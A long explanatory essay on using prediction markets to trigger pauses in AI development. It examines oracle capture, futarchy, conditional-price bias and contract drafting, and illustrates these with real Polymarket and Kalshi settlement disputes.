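# Oracle capture when prediction markets decide about AI development

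## How a market can drive a decision, and where it can be captured

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. The contracts cover elections, sport, asset prices and much else. Combined monthly volume on two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion by April 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). Some people want a contract's price or official outcome to trigger decisions, including some about AI, such as a pause in its development. Somebody must then rule on whether the event happened, and anyone who gains from one ruling has a reason to try to influence whoever makes it. Oracle capture means control of that ruling by a party that gains from a particular answer, through votes, bribes,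 threats or altered evidence.

### A contract at $0.30

The law firm Dechert's guide, *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, illustrates the basic contract with one that pays $1 if more than eight inches of snow fall in New York City on a named day. Suppose it trades at $0.30. One trader buys "yes" for 30 cents, and another buys "no" for 70 cents. The exchange holds the combined $1 until settlement (also called resolution), which is the official decision on how the contract turned out. If the contract settles yes, the yes-holder collects the dollar and gains 70 cents, while the no-holder loses the 70 cents they paid. If it settles no, the no-holder collects the dollar and gains 30 cents.

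Kalshi pairs buyers and sellers in roughly this way, according to *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of prediction markets that run on blockchains. Polymarket's original design let a trader hand over $1, receive one yes share and one no share, and sell whichever she did not want. In both cases, traders put up the dollar before anyone knows about the snow, so the exchange can pay either side and has no stake in the weather.

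A trader who thinks snow is 40% likely will spend $0.30 on a contract that pays $1 if it snows, because she expects to get back $0.40 on average, while someone who thinks it is 20% likely will take the other side. Their trades push the price towards a level where neither sees an easy profit, so people can read a price of $0.30 as roughly a 30% chance of snow. But if buyers offer $0.20 and sellers ask for $0.40, the contract has no single price, and a rule that refers to "the price" is ambiguous.

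Traders can also sell before the contract settles. Someone who buys at $0.30 and sells at $0.55 makes $0.25 per contract, however it settles. For traders who hold their contracts to the end, the payout depends entirely on the settlement. The total value of the positions they still hold is called the open interest.

### Who says that it snowed

The oracle is the person, body, vote or program that decides how a contract settles. The resolution source is the map, measurement, report or leaderboard that the oracle must consult. For the snow contract, the source might be an official reading from one weather station, and the oracle might be an exchange employee who looks it up.

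*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes two very different ways of resolving markets that are already in use. Kalshi's staff check each outcome against sources fixed in advance, and a committee decides ambiguous cases. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands unless someone else disputes it in time. Only about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Those go to a vote in which each unit of a tradable crypto token carries one vote, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of the tokens they have deposited, a penalty known as slashing.

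A blockchain needs an oracle for a technical reason. Each contract is a program, and thousands of computers run copies of it and must all reach the same result. If each computer looked up the snowfall on a website, one might find 7.9 inches and another, a minute later, 8.1, and the network could no longer agree on who was owed what. The programs therefore use only data already stored on the chain, as the Ethereum project's guide *Oracles* explains, so somebody has to put the outside fact there first. Every computer then reads the same entry and pays out on it, whether or not it is true. People who chose a blockchain to avoid trusting anyone must now trust whoever supplies the entry, which the guide calls the oracle problem. Traders on an ordinary exchange also have to trust whoever supplies the outcome, but they know whom to hold legally responsible.

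### Conditional markets and futarchy

Nobody chooses whether it snows. To compare choices, a market needs a further device. In a conditional market, trades count only if somebody takes a stated decision, and otherwise the operator refunds them. The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, explains it with an election. A contract pays $1 if the Democrats win, but every trade in it is void unless Hillary Clinton is the nominee. Say the price is $0.60. If the party nominates someone else, the buyer gets her 60 cents back and the seller owes nothing. The buyer can therefore ignore all the futures without Clinton. Writing C for her nomination and D for a Democratic win, the expected gain from buying is

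p(C) × (p(D given C) − 0.60),

which is zero exactly when the chance of a win with Clinton is 60%, however likely or unlikely her nomination may be. A party could run one such market for each possible candidate and pick the one with the highest price.

Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to govern in this way, under the motto "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, such as gross domestic product adjusted for leisure, health or the environment, and to oversee its measurement afterwards. Speculators would trade on the future value of that measure in two markets, one conditional on adopting a proposed policy and the other on keeping the status quo. Under the basic rule in Hanson's *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise expected national welfare.

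*An Introduction to Futarchy* (Buterin, 2014) gives a numerical example in which a government is deciding whether to bail out its banks. Each of two tokens will pay $1 for every trillion dollars of GDP in ten years, but one is valid only if the government bails out the banks and the other only if it doesn't. Over two weeks, the bailout token's price averages $24.94 and the other's averages $26.20. The government therefore doesn't bail out the banks, the operator reverses every trade in the bailout token, and holders of the other token wait ten years for their payout.

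Much depends on how "clearly" is defined. In Hanson's version for companies, the board must dismiss the chief executive if, for 90% of the last week of a quarter, buyers offer more for the company's stock on condition that he goes than sellers ask for it on condition that he stays. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, describes a simpler rule used at GE Energy. In 2005 and 2006, employees there traded securities on new technology ideas, and the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days won research money.

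Trades on an option that isn't chosen are refunded, so, as *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out, they have no financial consequences for anyone. A trader who sells an option down until the decision maker drops it gets all her money back, so successful sabotage can cost nothing. A more radical objection, in *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, is that no payout scheme can both reward traders for knowing what a policy would cause and let a government act on that knowledge.

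GE's rule and Hanson's are both price triggers, under which a decision follows when a market price passes a set level or overtakes a rival price. The alternative is a settlement trigger, under which a decision follows when a contract settles a certain way. A city could use a price trigger to order extra snowploughs as soon as the snow contract passed $0.60, and it would be acting on a forecast. It could also use a settlement trigger to release storm relief once the contract had settled yes, and it would then be acting on the oracle's ruling.

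### The price, the settlement and the evidence

Anyone who wants a particular result from such a market can work on it in three places.

One target for capture is the price. Before the Berlin state election of 1999, a party emailed its members and encouraged them to buy its contracts, hoping that a higher price would sway voters. Chen and colleagues, who retell the case, say the effect on the price was temporary. This fits Hanson's argument that manipulators can add noise to a price but cannot on average bias it. If other traders can see that someone is buying for reasons unrelated to information, they gain by selling to that buyer, and their sales push the price back. Buterin points out that this argument requires the traders willing to bet against the manipulator to have more money together than the manipulator does. That is plausible for a large election, but it needs checking for a specialised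 contract with a handful of traders.

An attacker can also corrupt the settlement decision, so that the ruling is false even though nobody has tampered with the event itself. For example, a policyholder might bribe an insurer's assessor to attribute a kitchen fire to a cause the policy covers. In the snow market, an attacker could bribe or threaten the employee who looks up the reading. If the oracle is a token vote, the attacker needs votes instead, and the share of voting weight that decides the outcome is the corruption threshold. After a false ruling, the contract pays the wrong side, even if the trading was honest and the price was close to $0.01 beforehand.

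The third place where a market can be captured is the evidence the oracle consults, or the event itself. Hanson remarks that a shop that pays its sales staff according to customer satisfaction should not let them run the customer survey. A trader betting on snowfall in New York can't change the weather, but one with access to the weather station could brush an inch of snow off the measuring board, and an honest employee would then report a false figure. Sometimes a trader can also cause the event, just as a homeowner can burn down his own house for the insurance.

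Most writing on prediction markets assumes that traders can't influence the event they bet on. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) drops this assumption and models two players who first trade and then each take an action that helps determine the outcome. Hanson considered the danger of traders causing harm to profit from their bets small, at least when the target is as large as a company or a country. The closest case he could find was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber, who in 2002 bet about $20,000 that its share price would fall and then set off a destructive program on a thousand of its computers. The attack caused $3 million in damage, but the share price did not fall, and the police soon caught him.

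Dai and colleagues found a much easier target in a contract that Polymarket offered from February 2026, on whether the price of Bitcoin would be higher at the end of a five-minute window than at its start. As soon as the contract opened, bursts of Bitcoin orders began to arrive on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, in the last ten seconds before each settlement, and the price move then partly reversed. The researchers flagged the 10% of windows with the most lopsided late orders. When the market gave one side at least a 90% chance just before the close, that side lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows, but 34% of the time in flagged windows where the late orders ran against it. Over two months, 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million in the flagged windows and broke even in the others.

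The researchers picked out those accounts by their profits and could not observe anyone's intentions, so some innocent winners may be among them. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, soon taken over a full minute, which a ten-second push can barely move. A group of 921 accounts, chosen by the same method, made $7.4 million in flagged windows in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. That drop makes the innocent explanations harder to believe. The oracle reported the market price of Bitcoin correctly throughout, including when somebody had pushed that price.

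### When a decision hangs on the answer

In an ordinary market, the bets limit what a false settlement is worth. A trader with 1,000 yes contracts gains $1,000 if a no becomes a yes, and will not sensibly pay more than that to bring it about. When the market drives a decision, that limit no longer holds, because she also gains whatever the decision is worth to her. This outside gain can be large even for somebody who owns no contracts. Once the city buys ploughing according to the snow market, the owners of the ploughs have an interest in the market even if they never bet.

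Chen and colleagues use influenza as their example. A health agency runs a market on how severe the coming flu season will be and orders vaccine according to the forecast. A vaccine maker probably knows something useful about the season and could earn money by trading honestly on that knowledge. It could also drive the forecast up to sell more vaccine, and if the order is big enough, the extra profit would exceed its losses on the bets.

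In their mathematical model, two traders each make one trade, and the first has an outside gain that rises with the final price. If the second trader knows this for certain, the first can in many cases still convey what she knows by making a trade that would be too costly as a bluff. If the second trader is unsure whether the first has an outside gain, and the possible gain is large enough, this no longer works and the price leaves out some information. Hidden interests therefore do more harm than declared ones. This is consistent with Hanson's rule that a chief executive may trade in the market on his own dismissal, but only under his own name.

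Declaring interests helps other traders, who can discount a suspicious purchase, but it does much less to protect the oracle, because nobody can trade against a bribe. Hanson argues that corrupt measurement is also unlikely to bias a futarchy, but his argument depends on the price trigger in his design. A conspirator would have to commit to falsifying the welfare statistics years later if the decision went one way but not if it went the other. He would also have to bet heavily on this himself, or convince rich speculators that he meant it, without alerting the authorities. Hanson is probably right about national statistics that several agencies compile independently. With a settlement trigger, however, the decision follows directly from the oracle's ruling, so a conspirator needs only one false answer, and traders who recognize it as false have no later market in which to correct it.

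## Choose what the market decides about AI

Before anyone trades, a designer has to decide what question the contract will cover and what happens when it settles or its price moves. Most published proposals on AI cover only half of this. Some propose a rule for slowing AI down but include no market, while others describe a market whose prices and outcomes don't trigger any decision.

### Rules without markets, and markets without rules

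The best-known kind of rule is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, gives the general form, in which a developer whose AI model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development until it does. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published similar frameworks. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire capability. His main example is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. Nobody can test that directly, so evaluators give the model easier tasks, such as answering biology questions, and infer from a poor result that it is still far from the tripwire. Because these tests are approximate, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, with safeguards starting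 when the model appears close to the tripwire. He does not propose a market, but the "if" is a yes-or-no question, so an exchange could list a contract on it and a government could make the "then" depend on how the contract settles.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) mathematically model a company that scales up a technology and can't later scale it back. The company learns about the dangers both by scaling up and by waiting. It is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company has learned or wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping the pace of development and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in, with no tax or penalty below it. If the company goes slower than the cap, it must have private reasons for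 caution, and reasons strong enough to hold back a company so willing to take risks should satisfy everyone else. Among the policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would still want to carry out later without having committed to it in advance. The model doesn't include a market, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it.

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes a way to decide when to slow AI development. A government agency or its contractor would run a set of AI models, called evaluators, with read-only access to every leading AI company's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would independently estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company continued as planned. A rule fixed in advance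 would combine the estimates into one figure, for example by taking the highest, and a pause would begin when that figure crossed a threshold. The pause would end once the estimated risk of resuming had fallen for a set period. Abaluck leaves the choice of threshold for separate analysis, but considers an extinction risk above 10% within a year clearly enough to justify immediate action.

The evaluators make forecasts without betting money. Abaluck would give them prices from public prediction markets as one input, and suggests that AI companies could run internal markets with money that staff must use to trade. He prefers models for the trigger because they can cover more kinds of event and update their estimates often, whereas a market needs active trading in every contract to be accurate. In his analysis of forecasting tests, the best models were about as accurate as the median member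 of the public and still less accurate than proven human forecasters, so he would require the evaluators to prove their forecasting ability before giving them any power. Capture would still be a danger without bets, since anyone who controlled the evaluators, or what they could read, would control the pause.

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, 2026) proposes real-money markets. Some contracts would cover employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. Others would cover capabilities, such as whether a machine can pass Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Few people trade on such questions now, partly because there are so few other traders that anyone who wants to buy or sell gets a bad price. AI companies, other large technology firms and donors would therefore sponsor the markets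 by paying traders who post competitive offers, though these traders would still risk their own capital. Students, employers and governments could consult the prices, but the prices would not automatically trigger any decision.

One real contract forecasts a pause in AI work but has no power to start one. It pays if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses any AI research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027, with The New York Times as the resolution source, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. It traded at 13% in June 2026.

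Hanson would give a money market legal force. Besides full futarchy, he has proposed a milder version in which the legislature keeps its powers but a market can veto bills. A bill would fail if traders' estimate of national welfare was clearly lower with the bill than without it. Such a market could block a law on AI but could not start a pause by itself. None of these authors proposes a money market whose result halts AI development, so a designer who wants one has to combine parts of their proposals.

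### The case for a binding market

People inside AI companies know things about their models that regulators don't, and a market lets them profit from that knowledge. Betting markets also have a good record. Hanson cites comparisons in which they beat national opinion polls at predicting US presidential elections 451 times out of 596, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. The Tony Blair Institute's *A Prediction (Worth Testing)* (2022) reports that internal markets at Google, Ford and a materials company improved on expert forecasts by up to 25%. These questions all had quick answers and many precedents, which questions about AI disasters lack, so the record is better evidence for markets on release dates or test results than for a market on mass deaths.

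The Tony Blair Institute uses Covid-19 to illustrate what a government might gain. In March 2020 the CDC, the American public health agency, advised the public not to wear masks. Suppose that a month earlier it had opened a market on whether it would judge, a year later, that endorsing masks had been the better policy. From a price of 80 cents, the agency would have learned that traders expected it to change its mind, and it could have changed its advice at once. The Institute thinks speculators would not have shared the agency's reluctance to act before studies had proved the benefit. A regulator of AI may face a similar problem. Abaluck argues that a dangerous capability may show up in tests only after some unmeasured capability has already become dangerous, and a forecast can prompt the regulator to act before then.

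Such a rule might also win support from people who disagree about AI, a point Karnofsky makes about if-then commitments. Someone who expects the dangerous capability soon and someone who thinks it will never arrive can accept the same rule, because the sceptic expects it to require little more than some testing. With a prediction market contract, they can also bet against each other.

To argue that the market should be binding, Hanson cites case studies in which governments consulted academic experts mainly to justify policies they had already chosen. If a price or a settlement starts the pause automatically, an AI company can't talk a minister out of it in the final week, but it can still try to influence the price or the ruling that settles the market. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that the ruling in its mask market is open to pressure. That ruling requires judgement, and the CDC would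 be judging its own past advice.

### Three ways to connect a contract to a pause

An invented example makes the options easier to compare. A pause would stop Lab A, a leading AI company, from developing more powerful models for six months. Avoiding the pause is worth $2 billion to Lab A, whether or not it holds any contracts. Evaluator E is an outside organisation that tests Lab A's models. Contract T (for threshold) and contract H (for harm) each pay $1 if they settle yes.

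| Design | Question | The pause starts if | Traders' payouts depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement trigger | Contract T: will evaluator E certify that Lab A's model meets a stated capability threshold? | T settles yes | E's certificate |
| Price trigger | Contract H: will an AI-assisted incident kill at least 1,000 people? | H trades above 5% for seven days | A later ruling on the deaths and on AI's part in them |
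| Choice between conditional markets | The same question as H, traded in two versions: one void unless the pause happens, one void if it does | The version with the pause is clearly cheaper | The same ruling, in whichever version still stands |

Under the settlement trigger, T's price has no effect on Lab A. T could trade at $0.90 for months without starting a pause, or at $0.05 on the day before E issues its certificate. The government could attach the pause directly to the certificate and leave out the market, but the market gives early warning. If T climbs from $0.10 to $0.60, the government and Lab A have time to prepare. However, using the market adds a step, because an oracle must read the certificate and rule on it.

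H's main attraction is that its price can trigger the pause before anybody has died. The pause can also begin without a ruling. But traders value H according to the ruling they expect later. If they think the oracle will refuse to blame AI for anything, H's price will stay low however dangerous Lab A's models become.

Futarchy chooses policies by comparing conditional markets, and here the policy is the pause. The Tony Blair Institute imagines a school board using this method to pick one of three literacy programmes. Its version also lets the board void all the trades and reconsider if every programme's chance of success is priced very low, say below 20 cents.

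For Lab A, only this design tries to measure whether a pause would help; T and H measure only danger. But it needs to measure more than deaths. On H's question alone, a pause that cut the risk from 2% to 1% would look better than no pause, even if it delayed a treatment that would have saved far more lives. The designer would need something closer to Hanson's measure of national welfare, with the benefits of AI included, and someone trustworthy to calculate it.

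### When a conditional price misleads

Suppose a regulator sees private test results and pauses Lab A only if they are alarming. After alarming results, the chance of an incident that kills 1,000 people is 10% without a pause and 6% with one. After reassuring results, it is 1%. Traders know all this but haven't seen the results. They will pay 6 cents for the version of H that stands only if there is a pause, and 1 cent for the version that stands only if there isn't. Anyone comparing the two prices would conclude that a pause makes a disaster six times as likely, when it actually cuts the risk after alarming results by 40%.

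Each price in a market of called-off bets is a correct conditional probability, P(A | B), which is the chance of A when we observe B. A decision maker instead needs P(A | do(B)), the chance of A when somebody brings B about. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight makes this objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), with the example of Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, wondering whether to dismiss Elon Musk. Traders may think a new chief executive would do slightly better. But if they have also heard that Denholm may hate Musk enough to wreck the company, his dismissal would suggest that the rumour was true, so they will bet on a lower share price if he goes. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same point in 2015 with a hidden cause, the survival of Kim Jong-Un's rule, that affected both an American election and the risk of nuclear attack.

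Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he replies that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices don't contain. To fix this, he prefers to let the market decide directly, so that the decision doesn't pass through a regulator with private test results.

Dynomight argues that this doesn't cure the problem, and uses two coins to show why. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way, and traders think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 for heads. When trading closes, the operator flips the coin with the dearer contract and refunds all trades on the other. Someone who wants heads and knows no more than this should choose coin A. But suppose traders expect to learn the truth about coin B before the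 close. A buyer who pays x for B's contract wins $1 if the coin always lands heads, because its price will then rise and the operator will flip it. If it always lands tails, the price will collapse and she gets x back. Her expected gain is

0.59 × (1 − x),

which is positive at any price below $1. Traders will therefore bid B's contract far above A's, even though B is slightly less likely to land heads.

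Bolton Bailey tried this with actual traders and revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. Hanson acknowledges in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that traders bid B far above A before the reveal. He attributes this to the information arriving after prices had formed but before the decision. By the close, the information was out and prices were a sound guide again. Hanson would therefore let people with the decision maker's information trade, and would announce each decision just before making it. If nobody knows in advance when the decision will come, he would open a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option alongside the two coins.

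Dynomight also offers a proof that no scheme of payouts can make traders always bid what they believe. Two traders might agree about every case in which the bets would stand, and disagree only about cases in which the operator would refund them. Their overall beliefs differ, but they expect the same payouts, so they will pay the same price and their bids won't show the difference. A commenter on Dynomight's post replies that the distortion matters less than it seems, because a buyer whose own bid would change the decision can no longer count on a refund. That may often keep the options ranked correctly even when the individual prices are wrong, but there is no general proof of this.

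Hanson's remedies would be hard to apply to Lab A. The company's staff run new tests all the time, so information keeps arriving between the price and the decision. Averaging the price over a week, which protects against a last-minute push, lengthens that gap. Letting insiders trade would bring in the people who know most about the model, but many of them work for the company that stands to gain $2 billion. Hanson also suggests deciding a few cases at random and using prices that count only in those cases. In his version, the government rolls two dice and, if both show one, tosses a coin to decide. That would create a 1 in 72 chance of a pause for no reason and a 1 in 72 chance of no pause despite alarming evidence. A government might tolerate the first risk, but it is hard to imagine one accepting the second.

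Abaluck concedes that his own scheme has a related limit. His forecasts assume that development continues, so a high figure shows that some action is needed but not which action would work. Dynomight would treat conditional prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically. That seems the right way to treat a comparison between pausing and not pausing, and it is a reason to begin with T or H, which are about danger, and to argue the case for a pause separately.

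### Why catastrophe pays nobody

Hanson notes that reading a price as a probability ignores any difference in what money is worth to traders in the two outcomes. This difference hardly matters for elections and printer sales, but it ruins a market on human extinction. A trader who puts the risk at 10% gains nothing by buying a yes contract for 10 cents, because she would not be alive to collect the dollar. If she sells the contract instead, she keeps the 10 cents in every future in which she is alive to spend it. Every trader is in the same position, so the price falls towards zero whatever they believe. A buyer could hope to resell at a profit before extinction, but only to someone with the same problem. Abaluck's 10% threshold for extinction could therefore use forecasts but not prices from a money market.

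H avoids this because it concerns 1,000 deaths, after which banks and exchanges would still be open. Its subtler problem is that traders lose money if their warning is heeded. Suppose the chance of the incident is 8% if Lab A carries on and 2% if it pauses. A trader who buys at 6 cents and prompts a pause is left with a contract worth 2. If traders expect a pause, H is worth 2 cents and nobody will pay more than 5. If they expect no pause, it is worth 8 cents, and their buying pushes the price past the 5-cent trigger. The price can settle only at about 5 cents, where traders think a pause is as likely as not and the contract is worth the average of 2 and 8. If the danger without a pause were 20%, the price would still stay near 5 cents, but traders would put the chance of a pause at about 83%. The price therefore stops reflecting the size of the danger just when the government most needs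 to know it.

The designer could copy Abaluck's forecasts by asking only about the case in which work continues and refunding all trades if there is a pause. H could then rise to 8 cents and reflect what traders believe about the risk. But that price would trigger the pause, and the trader who gave the warning would get her stake back with no profit. She would make money only if the government failed to act and people died. Refunds would also make it cheap to push the price past the trigger.

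Interest rates can also keep traders from correcting a small probability that is priced too high. Fradkin and colleagues point out that traders in long contracts need to earn at least the interest they could get elsewhere. Suppose H has a year to run and trades at 5 cents, and a trader is sure the true risk is 2%. She can buy "no" for 95 cents and expect to receive 98, a gain of 3 cents. If a bank would pay her 4% interest, or 3.8 cents, she does better to leave the price uncorrected, and a trigger at 5% could fire when the risk is 2%. Hanson would avoid this by making bets in bonds or index fund shares, so that the stakes earn a return until the bet settles.

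Designers therefore have reason to use proxies, events that happen sooner and more often than catastrophes and seem to be signs of them. Abaluck suggests model release dates, the test scores of unreleased models, security incidents short of disaster, and success at persuading people to do costly things. He would also track how much a model can speed up the training of other models, as a sign of approaching self-improvement. On one small training task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of roughly 52 times, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. Markets on these proxies settle within months and pay whoever was right. They also let a regulator check a forecaster's record before trusting the forecaster on rarer events, although someone good at predicting release dates may be no good at predicting epidemics.

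T is a proxy of this kind. It can settle within months, the winners can spend their winnings, and a yes doesn't require anyone to die. But Fradkin and colleagues observe that the quantity behind a contract is harder for a trader to distort when it is larger. No one can plausibly shift the national employment figures for a major occupation, for example. T depends on one certificate from one evaluator about one company's model, and that company has $2 billion at stake.

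## Write a question that can be settled

Contract T pays $1 if evaluator E certifies that Lab A's model meets a capability threshold, which the drafter still has to state. Whoever settles the contract will decide what the drafter's words mean. After the rapper Cardi B danced on stage at the 2026 Super Bowl, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi argued about whether she had given a "performance". Polymarket decided that she had, while Kalshi avoided the question and in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). The same bet could therefore have different results on the two exchanges.

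### A suit, a peace deal and a bitcoin sale

In 2025 Polymarket ran a contract that paid if Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, was photographed or filmed in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. On 24 June he attended a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that seemed to be made of the same fabric but were cut less traditionally than a business suit. The BBC called the outfit a suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, and a menswear expert told Wired that it met the technical definition. Polymarket's disputes are decided by token holders, who vote through a system called UMA. Calvin Hamilton, a member of the UMA community, argued in a comment quoted by DL News that under the rules, the outcome depended on what the media believed, not what voters believed.

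Traders on the other side had a precedent. Zelensky had worn a similar black outfit in May, and Polymarket had settled an identical contract for that month as no, according to Bankless. The first answer to the July contract was yes, but somebody challenged it, and 93% of the votes went to no. Polymarket settled it that way on 8 July, after $242 million of trading. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* adds that yes shares never rose above 20 cents in the final days. The price reflected traders' forecasts of the vote and had little to do with whether the outfit was a suit. A one-line definition of "suit" in the contract would probably have prevented the dispute.

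Polymarket drafted its contracts on peace between the United States and Iran much more carefully. The rules, copied in Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?*, defined a permanent peace deal as an agreement explicitly indicating that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or using equivalent language. Temporary agreements and progress in negotiations did not count. The two countries also had to sign or formally adopt a written agreement, or both governments had to confirm clearly and publicly that they had definitively reached one.

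On 14 June 2026 Donald Trump wrote that the deal with Iran was complete, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed a memorandum of understanding. By the next day, trading in the contracts for various dates had passed $345 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). Holders of yes could cite the memorandum's declaration of an "immediate and permanent" end to military operations, but holders of no could cite its requirement that both sides negotiate a final agreement within 60 days.

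The contract with a 15 June deadline raised a further problem, because Trump did not sign the memorandum until 17 June. Holders of yes relied on the public statements, while holders of no replied that Washington had never officially confirmed a qualifying agreement. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that on the day he signed, Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them". More than 99% of the votes cast by then were for yes, and Polymarket settled the contract as yes. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports that losing bettors have threatened to sue, and that one of them calculated that seven token holders cast just over half the votes.

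The ruling is easier to defend on the word "permanent" than on the date. The rules concerned the agreement's wording, which did describe the end as permanent, whatever Trump intended. It is much harder to decide whether a president's social media post counts as clear confirmation by a government, and the rules gave the voters no guidance on this.

Traders agreed on the facts but disagreed about how to settle a contract on whether Strategy, a company with a large reserve of bitcoin, would sell any by 11:59 p.m. on 31 May 2026. On 1 June, the company disclosed in an official filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin, for about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May. Holders of yes said the sale had happened in time, while holders of no said nobody outside the company had been able to confirm it by the deadline. According to the crypto firm Galaxy, the rules listed information from Strategy and blockchain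 data as the main resolution sources. The rules of the June version, reproduced in Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by June 30, 2026?*, set a deadline for the sale but none for the confirmation.

After the deadline, Polymarket added a note: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that one trader complained of losing $500,000, partly on bets that Polymarket had let him make on 1 June. He argued that trading should have stopped on the night of 31 May if only confirmation by then counted. UMA's voters chose no, and the contract settled on 3 June. A month later, two holders of yes, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in New York for breach of contract and deceptive practices. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of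 Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that they want the $1 per share that a yes would have paid. On the wording alone, they have the better argument. The note would have done no harm if Polymarket had published it in early May, when traders could still have taken it into account.

Vague wording also weakens the penalties meant to keep an oracle's voters honest. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, design a system that confiscates the deposits of people who vote for a false answer. They acknowledge that it cannot work when the wording supports two answers, because no vote is clearly false. A voter bribed to choose one reading casts the same vote as a voter who honestly prefers it, and can give the same reasons. If Lab A wanted to buy a ruling to avoid a pause, it would do better with an arguable question than a plain one.

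### How often traders challenge a settlement

Most contracts never cause this kind of trouble. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) covers Polymarket contracts created between January 2023 and May 2026. Of the 529,408 whose records would show a dispute, 1,634 (0.31%) had one. (Kota's higher figure of 1.5% is a share of proposed answers, not of markets.) But the disputed contracts had 8.6% of the trading volume, so on average they had about 30 times the volume of undisputed ones.

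Many challenges are also routine. Liu and colleagues sorted 3,323 UMA votes recorded before June 2026 by result. Voters decided "too early" in 53.9% of them, meaning somebody had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. Another 24.8% ended in yes, 19.3% in no and 2% in "unknown". On an ordinary exchange, a premature proposal is usually a nuisance. If T used such a system, though, a premature yes that nobody challenged would stop Lab A's work for six months, so T's rules should forbid any proposal until E has published its result.

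The rate of disputes depends heavily on where the answer comes from, as Mahrous's figures show:

| Resolution source | Contracts | Share that traders challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| Contract's own description only | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
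| Entertainment references, such as box-office trackers | 475 | 3.79% |

The last figure rests on only 18 disputes. To separate the effect of wording from that of subject, Mahrous compared each disputed contract with up to four undisputed ones that had the same topic, period and type of source. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules went with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Contracts with at least one clause for unusual cases, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of those with none. Among contracts with such clauses, however, those covering more cases had fewer disputes. Mahrous attributes this to people adding the clauses when they expect trouble, and says thorough clauses may then help. The comparison can't prove that better drafting prevents disputes, but it gives some support to writing short sentences and to covering many unusual cases if the drafter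 covers any.

One in 320 is still not a sensible estimate for T. Half of the contracts in Mahrous's full sample attracted less than about $3,500 of trading in total, and a challenger on UMA typically has to put down $750, so many of them would hardly have been worth challenging even if the settlement was wrong. Lab A would put down the same $750 to contest a yes that costs it $2 billion, and its challenge might succeed.

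T would also be a new kind of question. About 83% of the contracts in the sample shared their form with at least one other, often as one of thousands of near-copies about crypto prices or tennis scores. Traders already knew how the earlier ones had settled. Mahrous found that past contracts can be a poor guide to new forms. One of his models predicted very well which contracts would attract $1,000 of trading when he tested it on the period it had learned from. When he trained it on contracts up to the end of 2025 and tested it on later ones, it did little better than chance. That model predicted trading, not disputes, but an average taken from tennis and crypto contracts deserves similar caution. Whoever drafts T should assume that Lab A will challenge any yes resolution, and should word every sentence to withstand that challenge.

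### The price of precision

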